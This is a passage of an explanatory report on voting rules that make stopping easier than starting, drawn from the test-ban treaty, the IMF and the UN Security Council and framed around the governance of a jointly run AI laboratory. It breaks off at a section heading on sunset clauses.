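# Voting thresholds that depend on the direction of a decision: how they have worked in international organizations

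## How a voting rule can favour stopping over starting

The founding treaties of international organizations set how many votes a proposal needs. The number is usually the same whether the proposal would start something or end it. A few treaties, though, require more votes to start an activity than to stop it, or more to loosen a restriction than to tighten it, and a few others do the reverse. When members disagree, the threshold can determine which side gets its way.

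Some proposals for a joint AI laboratory, which several states would own and run, would make it easier to halt a system than to deploy it. Designers of such a laboratory therefore look at international bodies in other fields, where states have voted under unequal thresholds for decades. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) is an informal survey of such bodies, written with a joint AI project in mind.

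### The basic terms

A threshold is the number or share of votes that a proposal needs to pass. In the fifteen-member UN Security Council, it is nine votes. The default is what happens if no proposal gets enough votes. For example, when a motion to admit a new member falls short, the applicant remains a non-member. The default is easy to overlook because nobody has to vote for it.

A special majority, or supermajority, is any required share above one half. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) needs 85 percent of its total voting power to change members' quotas, the financial stakes that also determine most of their votes. Every threshold has a blocking minority, the smallest group of votes that can stop a proposal. When the threshold is 85 percent, members holding more than 15 percent of the votes can block a proposal. If a proposal needs s votes in a body of n members with one vote each,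 the blocking minority is n − s + 1, because once that many members withhold their support, only s − 1 votes remain.

A member that can block a decision alone has a veto. The UN Charter gives one to each of the five permanent members of the Security Council, which it lists by name. The United States has one over IMF decisions that need 85 percent of the votes because it holds more than 15 percent, and Forethought notes that it is the only country that can block these decisions alone. Where a body requires unanimity, every member has a veto. The Council of the European Union requires unanimity on subjects that member governments consider sensitive, according to its *Voting system*.

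Under a double majority, a proposal has to pass two counts. Most EU legislation needs the votes of at least 55 percent of the member states (15 of 27), and those states must contain at least 65 percent of the EU's population. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, fewer than four states cannot block a proposal, however large their combined population.

Under consensus, a decision passes without a vote count if no member present formally objects. The World Trade Organization usually decides this way. A state that is absent or stays silent does not block the decision.

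The effect of a threshold also depends on which members are counted. In *Absolute Voting Rules*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2005) imagined a body of 100 members in which 40 vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 abstain or are absent. If only members present and voting count, the proposal passes, even with a two-thirds threshold. If the rule requires a majority of all members, the proposal needs 51 votes and fails. Under that rule, an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. When the motion is to stop something, members who abstain to avoid taking sides therefore help to keep it going.

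### Subject, direction and the status quo

It is tempting to describe any demanding voting rule as one that makes action hard and restraint easy. That runs together three different arrangements.

A type-dependent threshold varies with the subject of a decision, regardless of its direction. The IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016) lists such thresholds. Setting the rate of charge on the Fund's credit takes 70 percent of the voting power, and selling gold takes 85 percent. Suspending a member's voting rights and restoring them both take 70 percent.

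A high threshold that applies equally to a step and its reversal protects whatever the default is. If raising or lowering quotas takes 85 percent of the vote, the present quotas are fairly safe, whether they are high or low. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, start from the common complaint that special majorities have a conservative bias. The bias is conservative in the sense that it favours what already exists, which is not always the cautious option. The same high threshold would preserve either a ban or a licence, depending on which the body had already adopted.

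A direction-dependent threshold favours one outcome, even when the status quo changes. The political scientist Adam Przeworski points out that special majorities do not logically have to protect the status quo. A constitution could let one option win whenever a large enough minority supports it, whether or not it is already in force. One example is a rule under which intellectual property rights would expand unless two-thirds objected.

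The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, which has yet to enter into force, sets a higher threshold for starting an inspection than for stopping one. According to the Centre for International Law's text, at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must vote to send inspectors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion. The inspectors must send in a progress report within 25 days of that approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to end it. That majority is 26, four fewer votes than starting an inspection requires.

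Voting thresholds that depend on the direction of a decision are uncommon. Most of the best-known cases set thresholds by type of decision or use a single high threshold, though a few include clauses that depend on direction. A substantive Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto whether it imposes sanctions or lifts them. The IMF sets its majorities by subject, with a small exception in its founding treaty, the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*. Most decisions about allocating the reserve asset that the Fund creates need an 85 percent majority, but a decision to reduce the rate of allocation does not.

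### Seven votes to deploy, four to halt

Suppose ten states run a system together, with one vote each. Deploying the system takes seven votes and halting it takes four. Before deployment, the system stays off by default, and any four members can keep it off even if the other six, a majority, vote to deploy it.

Once the system is running, it stays on unless members vote to halt it. Four of the ten members are still enough to stop it, but they can no longer do so just by withholding their votes. They must call a vote, turn up and vote for a halt. Members who want the system to keep running need seven of the ten to refuse a halt, because if only six refuse, the other four can carry the motion.

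When some members abstain, the outcome can depend on whether the system is already running, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose five members favour running it, three oppose it and two abstain. Five votes are too few to start the system, so it stays off if it has not yet been deployed. If it has already been deployed, it stays on, because three votes are too few to halt it.

Three different pairs of thresholds turn the same opinions into different results:

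| For running / for halting / abstaining | 7 to deploy, 4 to halt | 7 to deploy, 7 to halt | 6 to deploy, 4 to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 2 / 0 | On | On | On |
| 6 / 4 / 0 | Off | As before | Both motions pass |
| 5 / 5 / 0 | Off | As before | Off |
| 5 / 3 / 2 | As before | As before | As before |
| 3 / 7 / 0 | Off | Off | Off |

If it takes seven votes either to approve a launch or to undo one, four members can prevent a launch but cannot undo it afterwards. Relying on a single high threshold for safety is therefore a problem, because it makes a bad launch harder to approve but also harder to reverse.

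A treaty could also allow deployment unless four of the ten members object. If all ten vote, the result is the same as under a rule requiring seven votes in favour, because seven supporters leave at most three objectors. But if three support deployment, three object and four do neither, the system starts with the support of only three members.

The four-vote halt is a submajority rule, the term used in *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule 2005) for a rule that lets a minority change the status quo and not only defend it. Similarly, four of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court can put a case on its agenda, and international organizations often let a minority of a set size call an emergency session or force a roll-call vote. Most of these rules make a majority hear something or answer in public but do not settle the matter itself, so they are weak support for letting a minority shut down an expensive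 project.

Vermeule also considers a standard objection, that a later majority will just reverse the minority's decision. One reply is to reserve submajority rules for acts that are hard to reverse, such as releasing information. This reply does not apply to a halt, because members can switch the system back on. The other reply is to protect the minority's decision with further rules, and for a halt the obvious protection is the threshold for restarting.

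### Why the two thresholds must add up to more than the membership

How high that threshold has to be is a matter of arithmetic. Let n be the number of members, s the votes needed to start and t the votes needed to stop. Suppose k members want the activity running and the other n − k want it stopped. A motion to start passes if k is at least s. A motion to stop passes if n − k is at least t, which is the same as saying that k is at most n − t. If s is no larger than n − t, some value of k meets both conditions, and the same set of opinions can both start and stop the activity. To rule that out, s must be larger than n − t, or

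s + t > n.

In a ten-member body, thresholds of seven votes to start a system and four to stop it meet the condition, because they add up to 11, which is more than 10. Thresholds of six and four add up to only 10, so they fail. If six members are for the system and four are against, the six can start it, the four can stop it, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. The condition still holds when members abstain, because abstentions only reduce the votes on one side or the other.

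Dietrich and List (2007) proved this in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* as part of a more general theorem about groups that accept or reject propositions by fixed thresholds. A group of n members never accepts both a proposition and its negation if, and only if, the two thresholds add up to more than n. When every member takes a side, the group always accepts at least one of them if, and only if, the thresholds add up to no more than n + 1. If the sum is exactly n + 1 and every member takes a side, the group therefore accepts exactly one. Seven and four add up to eleven, so the default does not affect the outcome as long as somebody calls a vote and all ten members take a side.

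When the thresholds for starting and stopping add up to more than n + 1, where n is the number of members, there is a gap in which neither side has enough votes to change the situation. The test-ban council has 51 members, and its thresholds of 30 to start an inspection and 26 to stop one add up to 56. If between 26 and 29 members want an inspection, they are too few to start it, but if it is already under way, their opponents are too few to stop it. This gap is not necessarily a defect, because it makes the outcome less sensitive to one member changing its mind. In the ten-member body, which has no gap, one state can turn a 7 to 3 vote into a 6 to 4 vote and switch the system off, then change back and allow a restart. However, a gap also gives more weight to whatever is already happening.

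The condition holds when the thresholds are fixed numbers of votes in a fixed membership. It is less reliable when they are shares of the members present and voting, because attendance can change. Suppose a body of ten needs two-thirds of those voting to start an activity and 40 percent to stop it, which together exceed 100 percent. Six members are for the activity and four are against. If two opponents miss the first meeting, the motion to start passes by 6 to 2. If everyone attends the second meeting, the four opponents make up 40 percent of the vote and can stop the activity.

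### Three questions for every case

To see what a voting rule does, it helps to ask what happens if nobody acts, who can block a decision to start and who can block one to stop, and who decides which threshold applies.

The commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* describes a long dispute among the test-ban treaty's negotiators over what should happen if nobody acted. Some states wanted a "red-light" process, in which an inspection would go ahead unless the Executive Council voted it down before a deadline. Others wanted a "green-light" process, in which an inspection could start only after the Council had voted for it, and some of them wanted to require a two-thirds majority. The negotiators settled on 30 affirmative votes, four short of two-thirds. This compromise kept the green-light default for starting an inspection, but the rule for continuing one after the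 progress report has a red-light default.

The number of members needed to block a decision depends on its direction. On that council, 22 members can keep an inspection from starting, but it takes 26 to block a motion to end one. Which states make up a blocking minority matters more than how many there are. Where some members have more votes than others, or a veto, one country may be able to block a decision alone.

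The power to decide which threshold applies is less visible than the vote and can matter as much. In the EU, a text proposed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, or by the EU's foreign policy chief needs the support of 55 percent of member states, while the same text from anyone else needs 72 percent, according to the Council of the European Union. The test-ban treaty gives part of this power to the inspectors. At the progress report, stopping an inspection takes 26 votes in the treaty's 51-member Executive Council. If the Council lets the inspection continue, the inspection team may later recommend ending it. The inspection then ends unless two-thirds of all the members, 34, vote within 72 hours to carry on, according to the Centre for International Law's text of the treaty.

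## The International Monetary Fund: 85 percent to expand, a majority to cut back

The IMF lends foreign currency to member states that are struggling to pay for imports or foreign debts. Members that contribute more money have more votes, and more important decisions require larger majorities. Most thresholds are the same whichever direction a decision goes. The exceptions include two clauses that make it harder to expand or loosen something than to cut it back, but the Fund seems never to have used either.

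### How the votes add up

Each member has a quota, which sets how much it pays in and affects how much it can borrow. The Fund measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its unit of account. Under the IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2020), a member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota. All members also share 5.502 percent of the total votes equally, as "basic votes".

Basic votes help small states a little. Ethiopia's quota of SDR 300.7 million gives it 3,007 votes, but its total is 4,459, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026). The other 1,452 are basic votes. Ethiopia therefore has 0.06 percent of the quotas and 0.09 percent of the votes. The United States gets the same 1,452 basic votes on top of more than 800,000 from its quota, so it has about 17.4 percent of the quotas and 16.5 percent of the votes.

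An ordinary decision needs a majority of the votes cast. The two special majorities, 70 and 85 percent, are shares of the total voting power, so abstentions count against a proposal. The IMF's Articles and its own list of special majorities give these examples:

| Majority required | Decisions |
|---|---|
| More than half of the votes cast | Admitting a member; barring a member from borrowing; liquidating the Fund |
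| 70 percent of total voting power | Setting rates of charge; postponing a member's repayment; suspending or restoring a member's vote |
| 85 percent of total voting power | Changing quotas; selling gold or accepting it in payment; changing the standard repayment periods |
| 85 percent of total voting power and a count of members | Expelling a member (a majority of governors); amending the Articles (three-fifths of members) |

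Joseph Gold was the Fund's general counsel when it settled on these two figures. He wrote in *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund* (1976) that the drafters tended to use 70 percent for operational decisions that were more than routine, and 85 percent for decisions of greater importance to the monetary system. He added that no single explanation covers every decision in the 85 percent group.

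The United States has 16.5 percent of the votes, enough to block alone any decision that requires an 85 percent majority. Blocking a decision that requires 70 percent takes more than 30 percent of the votes, so the United States needs partners. Japan and China, the next two largest members, have about 6.1 percent each, which brings the total to only about 28.7 percent. Adding Germany, with 5.3 percent, brings it to 34 percent.

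The Group of Seven has about 41 percent of the votes, enough to block decisions that require either a 70 or an 85 percent majority. The 27 members of the European Union have about a quarter, so if they vote together they can block at 85 percent but not at 70. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have about 14 percent between them, just short of enough to block at 85.

The lower threshold, 70 percent, gives developing countries some power as a group. In Gold's figures for the voting shares agreed in 1976, the industrial members had 55.09 percent, other developed and more advanced developing members had 9.17, the major oil exporters had 9.90, and everybody else had about 25.8. The oil exporters and the poorer members together had about 35.7 percent, enough to block a 70 percent decision even if every other member supported it.

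The American veto is also hard to remove. The United States can use it to block any change in quotas, and no member's quota can change without that member's consent. Removing the consent requirement would take an amendment that every member accepts. The other members therefore cannot reduce the United States' share of the vote below 15 percent unless it agrees.

On a few questions, the Fund adjusts members' votes instead of the threshold. When it votes on waiving the conditions for a loan or barring a member from borrowing, a member gains one vote for every SDR 400,000 of its currency that others have drawn from the Fund and loses one for every SDR 400,000 it has borrowed. This gives creditors more influence over whether to relax the lending rules.

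### The clauses that depend on direction

SDRs are also a reserve asset, which governments count in their reserves alongside gold and foreign currency. The Fund creates them and distributes them to members in proportion to their quotas. *Legal Technique in the Creation of a New International Reserve Asset* (Gold, 1969) describes how a member that needs foreign currency transfers SDRs to another member, chosen by the Fund, and receives usable currency in return. The member does not have to promise to change its economic policies, which a loan would usually require.

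The Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat, decides on allocations of special drawing rights (SDRs) for periods that normally last five years, with an instalment each year. Approving an allocation takes 85 percent of the total voting power, and so does cancelling SDRs that members have already received. Under Article XVIII, Section 4(d), however, a majority of the votes cast is enough to cut the rate of allocation partway through a period in response to unexpected major developments.

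Suppose the Governors have approved five yearly instalments, and after the second, members with 60 percent of the votes start to worry about inflation. If everyone votes, they can reduce the remaining three. Restoring the original rate would then take 85 percent, and the United States could block that on its own.

This exception is narrow because it covers only SDRs that the Fund has promised but not yet handed out. The Governors also need a proposal from the Managing Director, who heads the Fund's staff. The Executive Board, the group of about two dozen directors who run the Fund from day to day, must agree to the proposal, and the Managing Director must first establish that it has broad support. The Governors or the Executive Board can ask for a proposal, but the Managing Director may report back that none has enough support. A bare majority that wants a cut may therefore never get to vote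 on one.

Article XXVII, on emergencies, lets the Executive Board suspend some of the Fund's operating rules for up to a year with 85 percent of the total voting power. These include the conditions for borrowing, the repayment rules and some of the charges. The Governors can extend the suspension for up to two more years, again with 85 percent, but only if they find that the emergency continues. The Executive Board can end the suspension at any time with a majority of the total voting power. A parallel clause covers the rules for using SDRs.

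Members can therefore bring the ordinary rules back in two ways. Those with just over half of the votes can end the suspension early, and those with just over 15 percent can block an extension, so that the suspension expires after the first year. The United States could block an extension alone. The clause combines a direction-dependent threshold with a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless members renew it. Because the two thresholds add up to more than 135 percent of the total voting power, both motions could pass only if some members changed their minds between the votes.

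Liquidating the Fund, the most drastic way to stop its operations, has a lower threshold than either of these suspensions. Only the Board of Governors can do it, but the Articles set no special majority, so an ordinary majority is enough. In an emergency, if the Executive Board thinks liquidation may be necessary, it can halt all operations until the Governors decide. This also takes only an ordinary majority, a lower threshold than the one for relaxing the Fund's repayment rules.

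By contrast, the Fund needs the same 70 percent of the votes to suspend a member's voting rights as to restore them. Members with a little over 30 percent can therefore block a suspension or, once a member has lost its vote, prevent it from getting the vote back. The Fund can suspend these rights only if a member keeps breaking its obligations after the Fund has barred it from borrowing, which takes an ordinary majority. It suspended Zimbabwe's voting rights in 2003 and restored them in 2010.

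Under the Fund's formal rules, expelling a member is harder than readmitting one. Expulsion requires a majority of the governors, together holding 85 percent of the total voting power. The Articles set no special majority for admitting a member, so an expelled state could return by a majority of the votes cast.

The Fund's rules on exchange rates also set unequal thresholds. The Fund could, by an 85 percent majority, bring back a system in which members fix official values (par values) for their currencies. An ordinary majority could then object to a par value that a member proposed, but objecting to a member's decision to abandon its par value would take 85 percent, as Gold explains. A member could therefore leave the system more easily than it could join on terms that other members disliked. This clause protects national freedom of action more than it protects caution. It has not been used,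 because the Fund has not reintroduced par values.

The clause on reducing SDR allocations has also had few chances to apply. The Fund has made four rounds of general allocations, in 1970 to 1972, 1979 to 1981, 2009 and 2021. It distributed the first two in yearly instalments, as the Governors had decided. It distributed each of the last two all at once, so there was no later instalment to cut. The Fund has never cancelled SDRs either, and Gold thought even in 1969 that a world surplus of reserves was unlikely.

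The emergency clause seems not to have been used either, even in the financial crisis of 2008 or the pandemic of 2020. One likely reason is that the Fund can respond more easily by waiving some conditions for individual borrowers or creating new kinds of loan than by suspending its rules. The Fund offers little evidence of how governments behave when stopping takes fewer votes than starting. Its clauses show only that states have been willing to agree to such a rule.

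The Articles also set out who resolves disputes about their meaning, including disputes about which majority a decision needs. The Executive Board rules first. Any member can then take the question to the Board of Governors, which refers it to a committee whose members have one vote each. The committee's ruling stands, whichever way it went, unless the Governors overturn it by an 85 percent majority. A single member with more than 15 percent of the votes can therefore keep in place an interpretation that most others reject.

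### From four-fifths to 85 percent

The 1944 Articles required four-fifths of the voting power to change quotas. This then gave the United States a veto, since it would have had about 28 percent of the votes if all 44 countries with a figure in the original list of quotas had joined. Raising the threshold to 85 percent would not have added to its power to block changes.

The move mattered to the six members of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, because together they could block a decision that needed 85 percent of the votes but not one that needed 80. In 1968, *Time* reported that the six would probably receive $1.8 billion of the first $10 billion of SDRs. Because allocations follow quotas, the six must have had about 18 percent of the quotas, or 16 or 17 percent of the votes once basic votes are included.

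There is good evidence that this was the purpose. In April 1967, while governments were still negotiating what became the SDR, the EEC's finance ministers met in Munich and endorsed an 85 percent majority for general changes in quotas and for creating reserves. They also wanted that majority to include at least half of the main creditor countries. The notes to Deming's *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of the Treasury for Monetary Affairs* reproduce a passage from an official history of the Fund that records these demands.

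Frederick Deming, one of the American negotiators, wrote this memorandum a few weeks after the Munich meeting. He called the possibility of an EEC veto a major concern. He warned that the six might vote as a unit, and that France could then impose a refusal on partners who were more willing to create reserves. He wanted a very high majority combined with some way to prevent a veto by one country or a small group. He did not offer in the memorandum to give up the veto that the United States already had. Developing countries also objected to parts of the European voting plan because they thought it discriminated against them.

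Deming was arguing a case, and his account probably makes the French look more obstructive than they would have admitted. It also suggests that the six were less united than their common position implied. He says the Dutch representative defended that position while fundamentally disagreeing with it, and that the German chairman of the negotiating group disagreed too. The Europeans demanded a joint veto, but France seems to have pressed hardest for it.

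The Europeans got their threshold at a meeting of ten leading financial powers in Stockholm in March 1968. Time reported that the United States dropped its objections and that the delegates accepted a French demand to give the EEC a veto over major decisions. France still refused to sign the final communiqué because it thought SDRs had become too much like money. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Fund's Governors approved the amendment on 31 May 1968 and it took effect on 28 July 1969. The provision on SDRs in today's Articles requires the 85 percent majority but not the separate count of creditor countries.

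The reason for exempting cuts in the rate of allocation is less clear. The exemption suits governments that worried about creating too much money, and Deming described the Europeans as generally more cautious about new reserves than the Americans. A European origin is therefore plausible, although the demands recorded from Munich concern only the high majority for creating reserves.

By the mid-1970s, the United States had its own reason to want an 85 percent threshold. Oil-exporting states were about to double their combined share of the quotas, so the industrial countries' share had to fall. Gold reports that the United States accepted a drop in its voting share from 20.75 to 19.96 percent on the understanding that decisions still requiring an 80 percent majority, including amendments, would require 85 percent. Without the higher threshold, it could have lost its veto over those decisions.

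The same amendment, which took effect in 1978, reduced nearly all the Fund's special majorities to two levels, 70 and 85 percent, but greatly increased the number of decisions that required a special majority. The EEC first sought the 85 percent majority to gain a veto, and the United States later extended its use to keep one, so neither chose it mainly to make the Fund more cautious.

### What members do after the vote

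The Executive Board rarely takes formal votes. The chair normally judges whether directors with enough voting power support a proposal, without counting votes. The thresholds still matter because directors know which members could block a decision if it went to a vote. A proposal that needs 85 percent usually goes no further if the United States does not support it, so few US vetoes appear in the voting record.

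In 2020 the United States opposed a large new allocation of SDRs, and the Fund did not proceed with one. The next administration supported an allocation, and in August 2021 the Governors approved one worth about $650 billion, the largest in the Fund's history. American law also influenced its size. The Treasury may support an allocation without new legislation only if the American share within one allocation period is no larger than the country's quota. The American share in 2021 was about $113 billion, slightly less than the quota.

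After the Governors approve an amendment or quota increase, members must still accept the amendment, or consent to their own new quotas, through national procedures that often involve a legislature. A government can vote for a change and then delay it for years if its parliament does not agree. The old arrangement stays in place until enough members have accepted or consented.

The dates in the Articles show how long an amendment can take to come into effect. The first amendment took effect 14 months after the Governors approved it. An amendment to make a special one-time allocation of SDRs, which the Governors adopted in September 1997, did not take effect until August 2009, after the US Congress had authorized American acceptance.

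The 2010 reform had a similar delay. The Governors approved a doubling of the Fund's total quotas and a shift of shares towards large emerging economies. The increase needed consent from members with 70 percent of the quotas, a share the others could reach without the United States. But it also depended on an amendment about the composition of the Executive Board, which three-fifths of the members, with 85 percent of the votes, had to accept. The American administration had supported the package, but Congress did not approve it for five years.

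Meanwhile, the Fund kept extending the deadline for consent. On 17 December 2015, the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2015) proposed another six months. Congress passed the necessary legislation that month, and the amendment took effect on 26 January 2016. A few members can remain outside a quota increase even then. In May 2025, two had still not consented to their own increases from the 2010 reform (IMF, 2025).

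The Governors approved the next increase in December 2023 (IMF, *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas*, 2023). It would raise every quota by 50 percent, taking the total from about SDR 476 billion to 715 billion. Because the increase is proportional, the United States would keep its veto.

This time the 85 percent threshold applies directly to national consent. No quota goes up until members with at least 85 percent of total quotas have consented in writing. The Fund also plans to reduce the New Arrangements to Borrow, its credit lines from a group of richer members. Lenders with at least 90 percent of that credit must agree, so one lender with more than a tenth of it could delay the whole increase.

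By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of the quotas had consented, 12.22 percentage points short of the required 85 percent. Members other than the United States together hold about 82.6 percent, so the increase cannot take effect without American consent. Because the count uses quotas and leaves out basic votes, the smallest members have even less weight than in the Fund's own votes.

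Postponing the deadline is much easier. The Governors' resolution lets the Executive Board extend the deadline as often as it likes. For the extension due in November 2025, the Board used a procedure called lapse of time, in which a decision passes without a meeting unless a director objects by a set date. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) was ready on 31 October, and the directors had until 7 November to object.

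In May 2026 the Board gave members six more months, until 15 November, to consent to the quota increase, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). Yaregal reported that the increase still needed members' consent in late August, more than two and a half years after the Governors had approved it.

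## The UN Security Council: procedural votes, vetoes and the power to keep a measure in force

The UN Security Council can order every member state to stop trading with a country or selling it weapons. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a permanent member can veto any Council decision except a procedural one. The same threshold applies to imposing a measure and to lifting it, so a permanent member can block a measure before it is adopted or keep it in force afterwards by vetoing its repeal. Since the 1990s, members have sometimes changed this by writing into a resolution what happens if a later vote fails.

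### Nine votes, with or without a veto

Each of the fifteen members has one vote. A procedural decision passes with nine votes from any members. Every other decision also needs nine, and it fails if China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States votes against it.

Although Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members, in practice any of them can abstain without blocking a resolution, as the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's first years, counts 64 apparently substantive decisions between 1946 and 1954 that passed while at least one permanent member abstained. In 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council when the other members voted to help South Korea resist an invasion. The Soviet government called those votes illegal, but the other members replied that staying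 away was not the same as voting no.

The nine-vote requirement gives the elected members some power too. Any seven members can block a proposal by withholding their support, even if all five permanent members want it. Until 1965 the Council had eleven members and a threshold of seven, so five members could do the same. The great powers pointed out this blocking power in 1945, when they defended the veto to smaller states.

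### The vote on which vote to take

The veto applies only to some decisions, so it matters who classifies them, but the Charter does not specify who does so. At the San Francisco conference that drafted the Charter, smaller states sent the great powers a list of questions about the veto. The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China answered in a joint statement in June 1945, which France endorsed.

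In their statement, the four governments classed decisions about the Council's rules, meetings, subsidiary bodies and invitations to other states as procedural. No single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute, but the veto would apply to any further step, even an early one such as an investigation. The governments argued that such a step could begin a chain of events that ended with the Council having to use force, and that a great power should be able to stop it at the start.

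The governments that sponsored the 1945 San Francisco conference thought it unlikely that important disputes would arise over whether a matter was procedural. If one did, the Council would vote on that "preliminary question", and a permanent member could veto that too. A permanent member could therefore use what diplomats called the double veto, voting once to make a proposal substantive and again to defeat it.

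The Council voted five times between 1946 and 1950 on the preliminary question of whether a matter was procedural. In 1948 it considered setting up a subcommittee to hear evidence about the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. Both sides could cite the San Francisco statement, which listed the creation of subsidiary bodies as procedural and investigations as non-procedural. Eight of the eleven members voted to treat the matter as procedural, but the Soviet Union voted against, and the French president of the Council ruled that its vote had defeated the motion. Four elected members challenged him. Under the Council's rules, a president's ruling stands unless members overrule it, and only six voted to do so, one short of the seven needed. The Soviet Union then vetoed the subcommittee itself, which had nine votes in favour.

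Eight votes in favor had also not been enough to make a matter procedural in 1946 and 1947. The 1946 dispute was over keeping Franco's Spain on the Council's list of business, and the 1947 dispute was over asking the General Assembly for recommendations on fighting along Greece's borders. The remaining vote from 1946, on postponing two membership applications, won only five supporters and would have failed even without a veto.

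In 1950, an attempted double veto failed. A majority of the Council wanted to invite the People's Republic of China to a discussion of Taiwan, while the rival government on Taiwan still held China's permanent seat. That government's delegate voted against calling the invitation procedural and claimed a double veto. The Council's British president still ruled that the matter was procedural and asked who wished to overrule him. No member voted for or against overruling him or registered an abstention, so the ruling stood. The delegate could only have his protest put on the record.

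In both 1948 and 1950 the president's ruling stood by default because its opponents could not find seven votes to overturn it. The same thing happened in 1959, when an Italian president treated the creation of a subcommittee on the fighting in Laos as procedural and the Soviet Union failed to change the outcome. Sievers and Daws (2015), both authorities on Council procedure, wrote in *Is the process for recommending an SG a “procedural” or a “substantive” question?* that the 1959 case leaves some doubt about whether the double veto is still valid. But in *Eight points on ‘preliminary question’ or ‘double veto’*, Sievers and Daws (2020) called the power to veto the preliminary question firmly established.

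Nobody has tested which of these is right, because members have tacitly agreed on the nature of every resolution put to a vote since 1959. Most of the early disputes were about subsidiary bodies or relations with the General Assembly, and practice in both areas became settled. The Council now treats the agenda, invitations, adjournments and calls for an emergency session of the Assembly, among other matters, as procedural. A permanent member could probably still use the double veto on a proposal outside the accepted list. But if the Council's president was hostile, the member might need nine votes to overrule the president, and the presidency changes every month.

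### What a procedural majority can do

Procedural votes have become more common. *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) lists 32 up to August 2025, 15 of them in 2020 or later and eight in 2024 alone. The 2024 figure slightly overstates the trend, because four of those eight votes were on agendas that nobody opposed, and Russia demanded them to protest against an earlier defeat.

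Of the 32 motions, 18 passed and 14 failed. Thirteen of the 18 passed over the objection of a permanent member and would have failed if the veto had applied. Such objections were even more common in earlier years. *In Hindsight*, by the research group Security Council Report, found that 18 of 21 procedural motions passed between 1990 and 2017, and that at least one permanent member voted against 17 of those 18.

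Nineteen of the 32 votes concerned the agenda. The Council adopts its agenda at the start of every formal meeting, so a state that wants to prevent the meeting objects then. China objected to meetings on human rights in North Korea every year from 2014 to 2017 and lost each time, twice by one vote. States that want such a meeting often secure the votes beforehand. Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024) describes how nine or more members have signed the letter requesting a meeting, which guarantees enough votes to hold it.

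A proposal needs nine votes in favour to pass, however few members vote against it. In March 2024, Russia asked for a meeting on the 25th anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Three members voted for it, twelve abstained and nobody voted against, so the meeting did not take place. Russia tried again three days later and got six votes, with nine abstentions. Abstaining let these states stop the meeting without openly voting to silence Russia.

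Winning or losing a procedural vote may not matter much. In 2018 a proposal to hear the UN's human rights chief on Syria received eight votes, one short of the number needed, but he gave his briefing immediately afterwards at an informal meeting, where the formal rules do not apply. In October 2017, Russia moved to postpone a vote on extending the mandate of investigators who were identifying the users of chemical weapons in Syria. The motion failed by 4 votes to 8, with three abstentions, but Russia then vetoed the extension.

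A procedural majority can at most send a subject elsewhere. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning the attack. Two days later the Council voted 11 to 1, with China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstaining, to call an emergency special session of the General Assembly. Russia again cast the only vote against, but it had no veto because the decision was procedural. Sievers and Daws do not include this vote in the 32 votes they count, all of which concerned how the Council runs its own meetings.

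On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. The session showed how isolated Russia was, but the Assembly could only recommend action, not impose binding sanctions, and the war went on. The procedural rule lets a majority of the Council decide what is discussed and where, but each permanent member can still veto binding measures.

### The reverse veto

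Suppose the Council votes on a trade ban with no end date. Any permanent member can veto the ban before it is adopted. Once adopted, the ban stays in force until the Council passes a new resolution to end it. That resolution also needs nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member can keep the ban in force.

The international lawyer David Caron called this the reverse veto in 1993. Most criticism of the veto had been that it kept the Council from acting. Once the Cold War ended and the Council began to act often, its inability to end measures became a problem too. Caron, who was writing about the Council's legitimacy, worried that a measure could continue in the name of the whole Council after most members had stopped supporting it. A state that voted for sanctions might also be giving one permanent member control over when they ended.

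The Council's sanctions on Iraq stayed in force unless its members agreed to ease them. In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council voted 13 to none to ban almost all trade with Iraq. The ceasefire resolution of April 1991 kept most of the ban. Iraq could export freely again only once the Council agreed that it had given up its most dangerous weapons. The Council reviewed the restrictions on imports every 60 days, but they continued if a review ended without agreement.

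American officials said they would not support lifting the sanctions on Iraq while Saddam Hussein was in power, although the resolutions set no such condition. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the sanctions, but the United States and the United Kingdom could each veto this. The Council let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, and the first supplies arrived in 1997. It lifted the general trade ban only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed Saddam Hussein's government.

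The Iraq sanctions are a less clear example than they appear, because Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years and some members had their own reasons to keep the sanctions. No state forced a vote on a resolution to end them, so it is impossible to say when, or whether, nine members would have supported one. The expectation of a veto was enough to prevent a vote, as it was with the American veto at the IMF.

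The sanctions on Libya are a smaller example. The Council had imposed them over the bombing of two airliners, one American and one French. By 2003 Libya had agreed to pay much more to the families of the American flight's victims than to those of the French flight's, and France threatened to veto lifting the sanctions. On 9 September the Council unanimously postponed its vote by three days. Libya reached an outline agreement with the French families in the meantime, and the Council lifted the sanctions on 12 September. France could hold out for more compensation because the sanctions would stay in force until it agreed to let them end.

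### Sunset clauses move the veto to the other side

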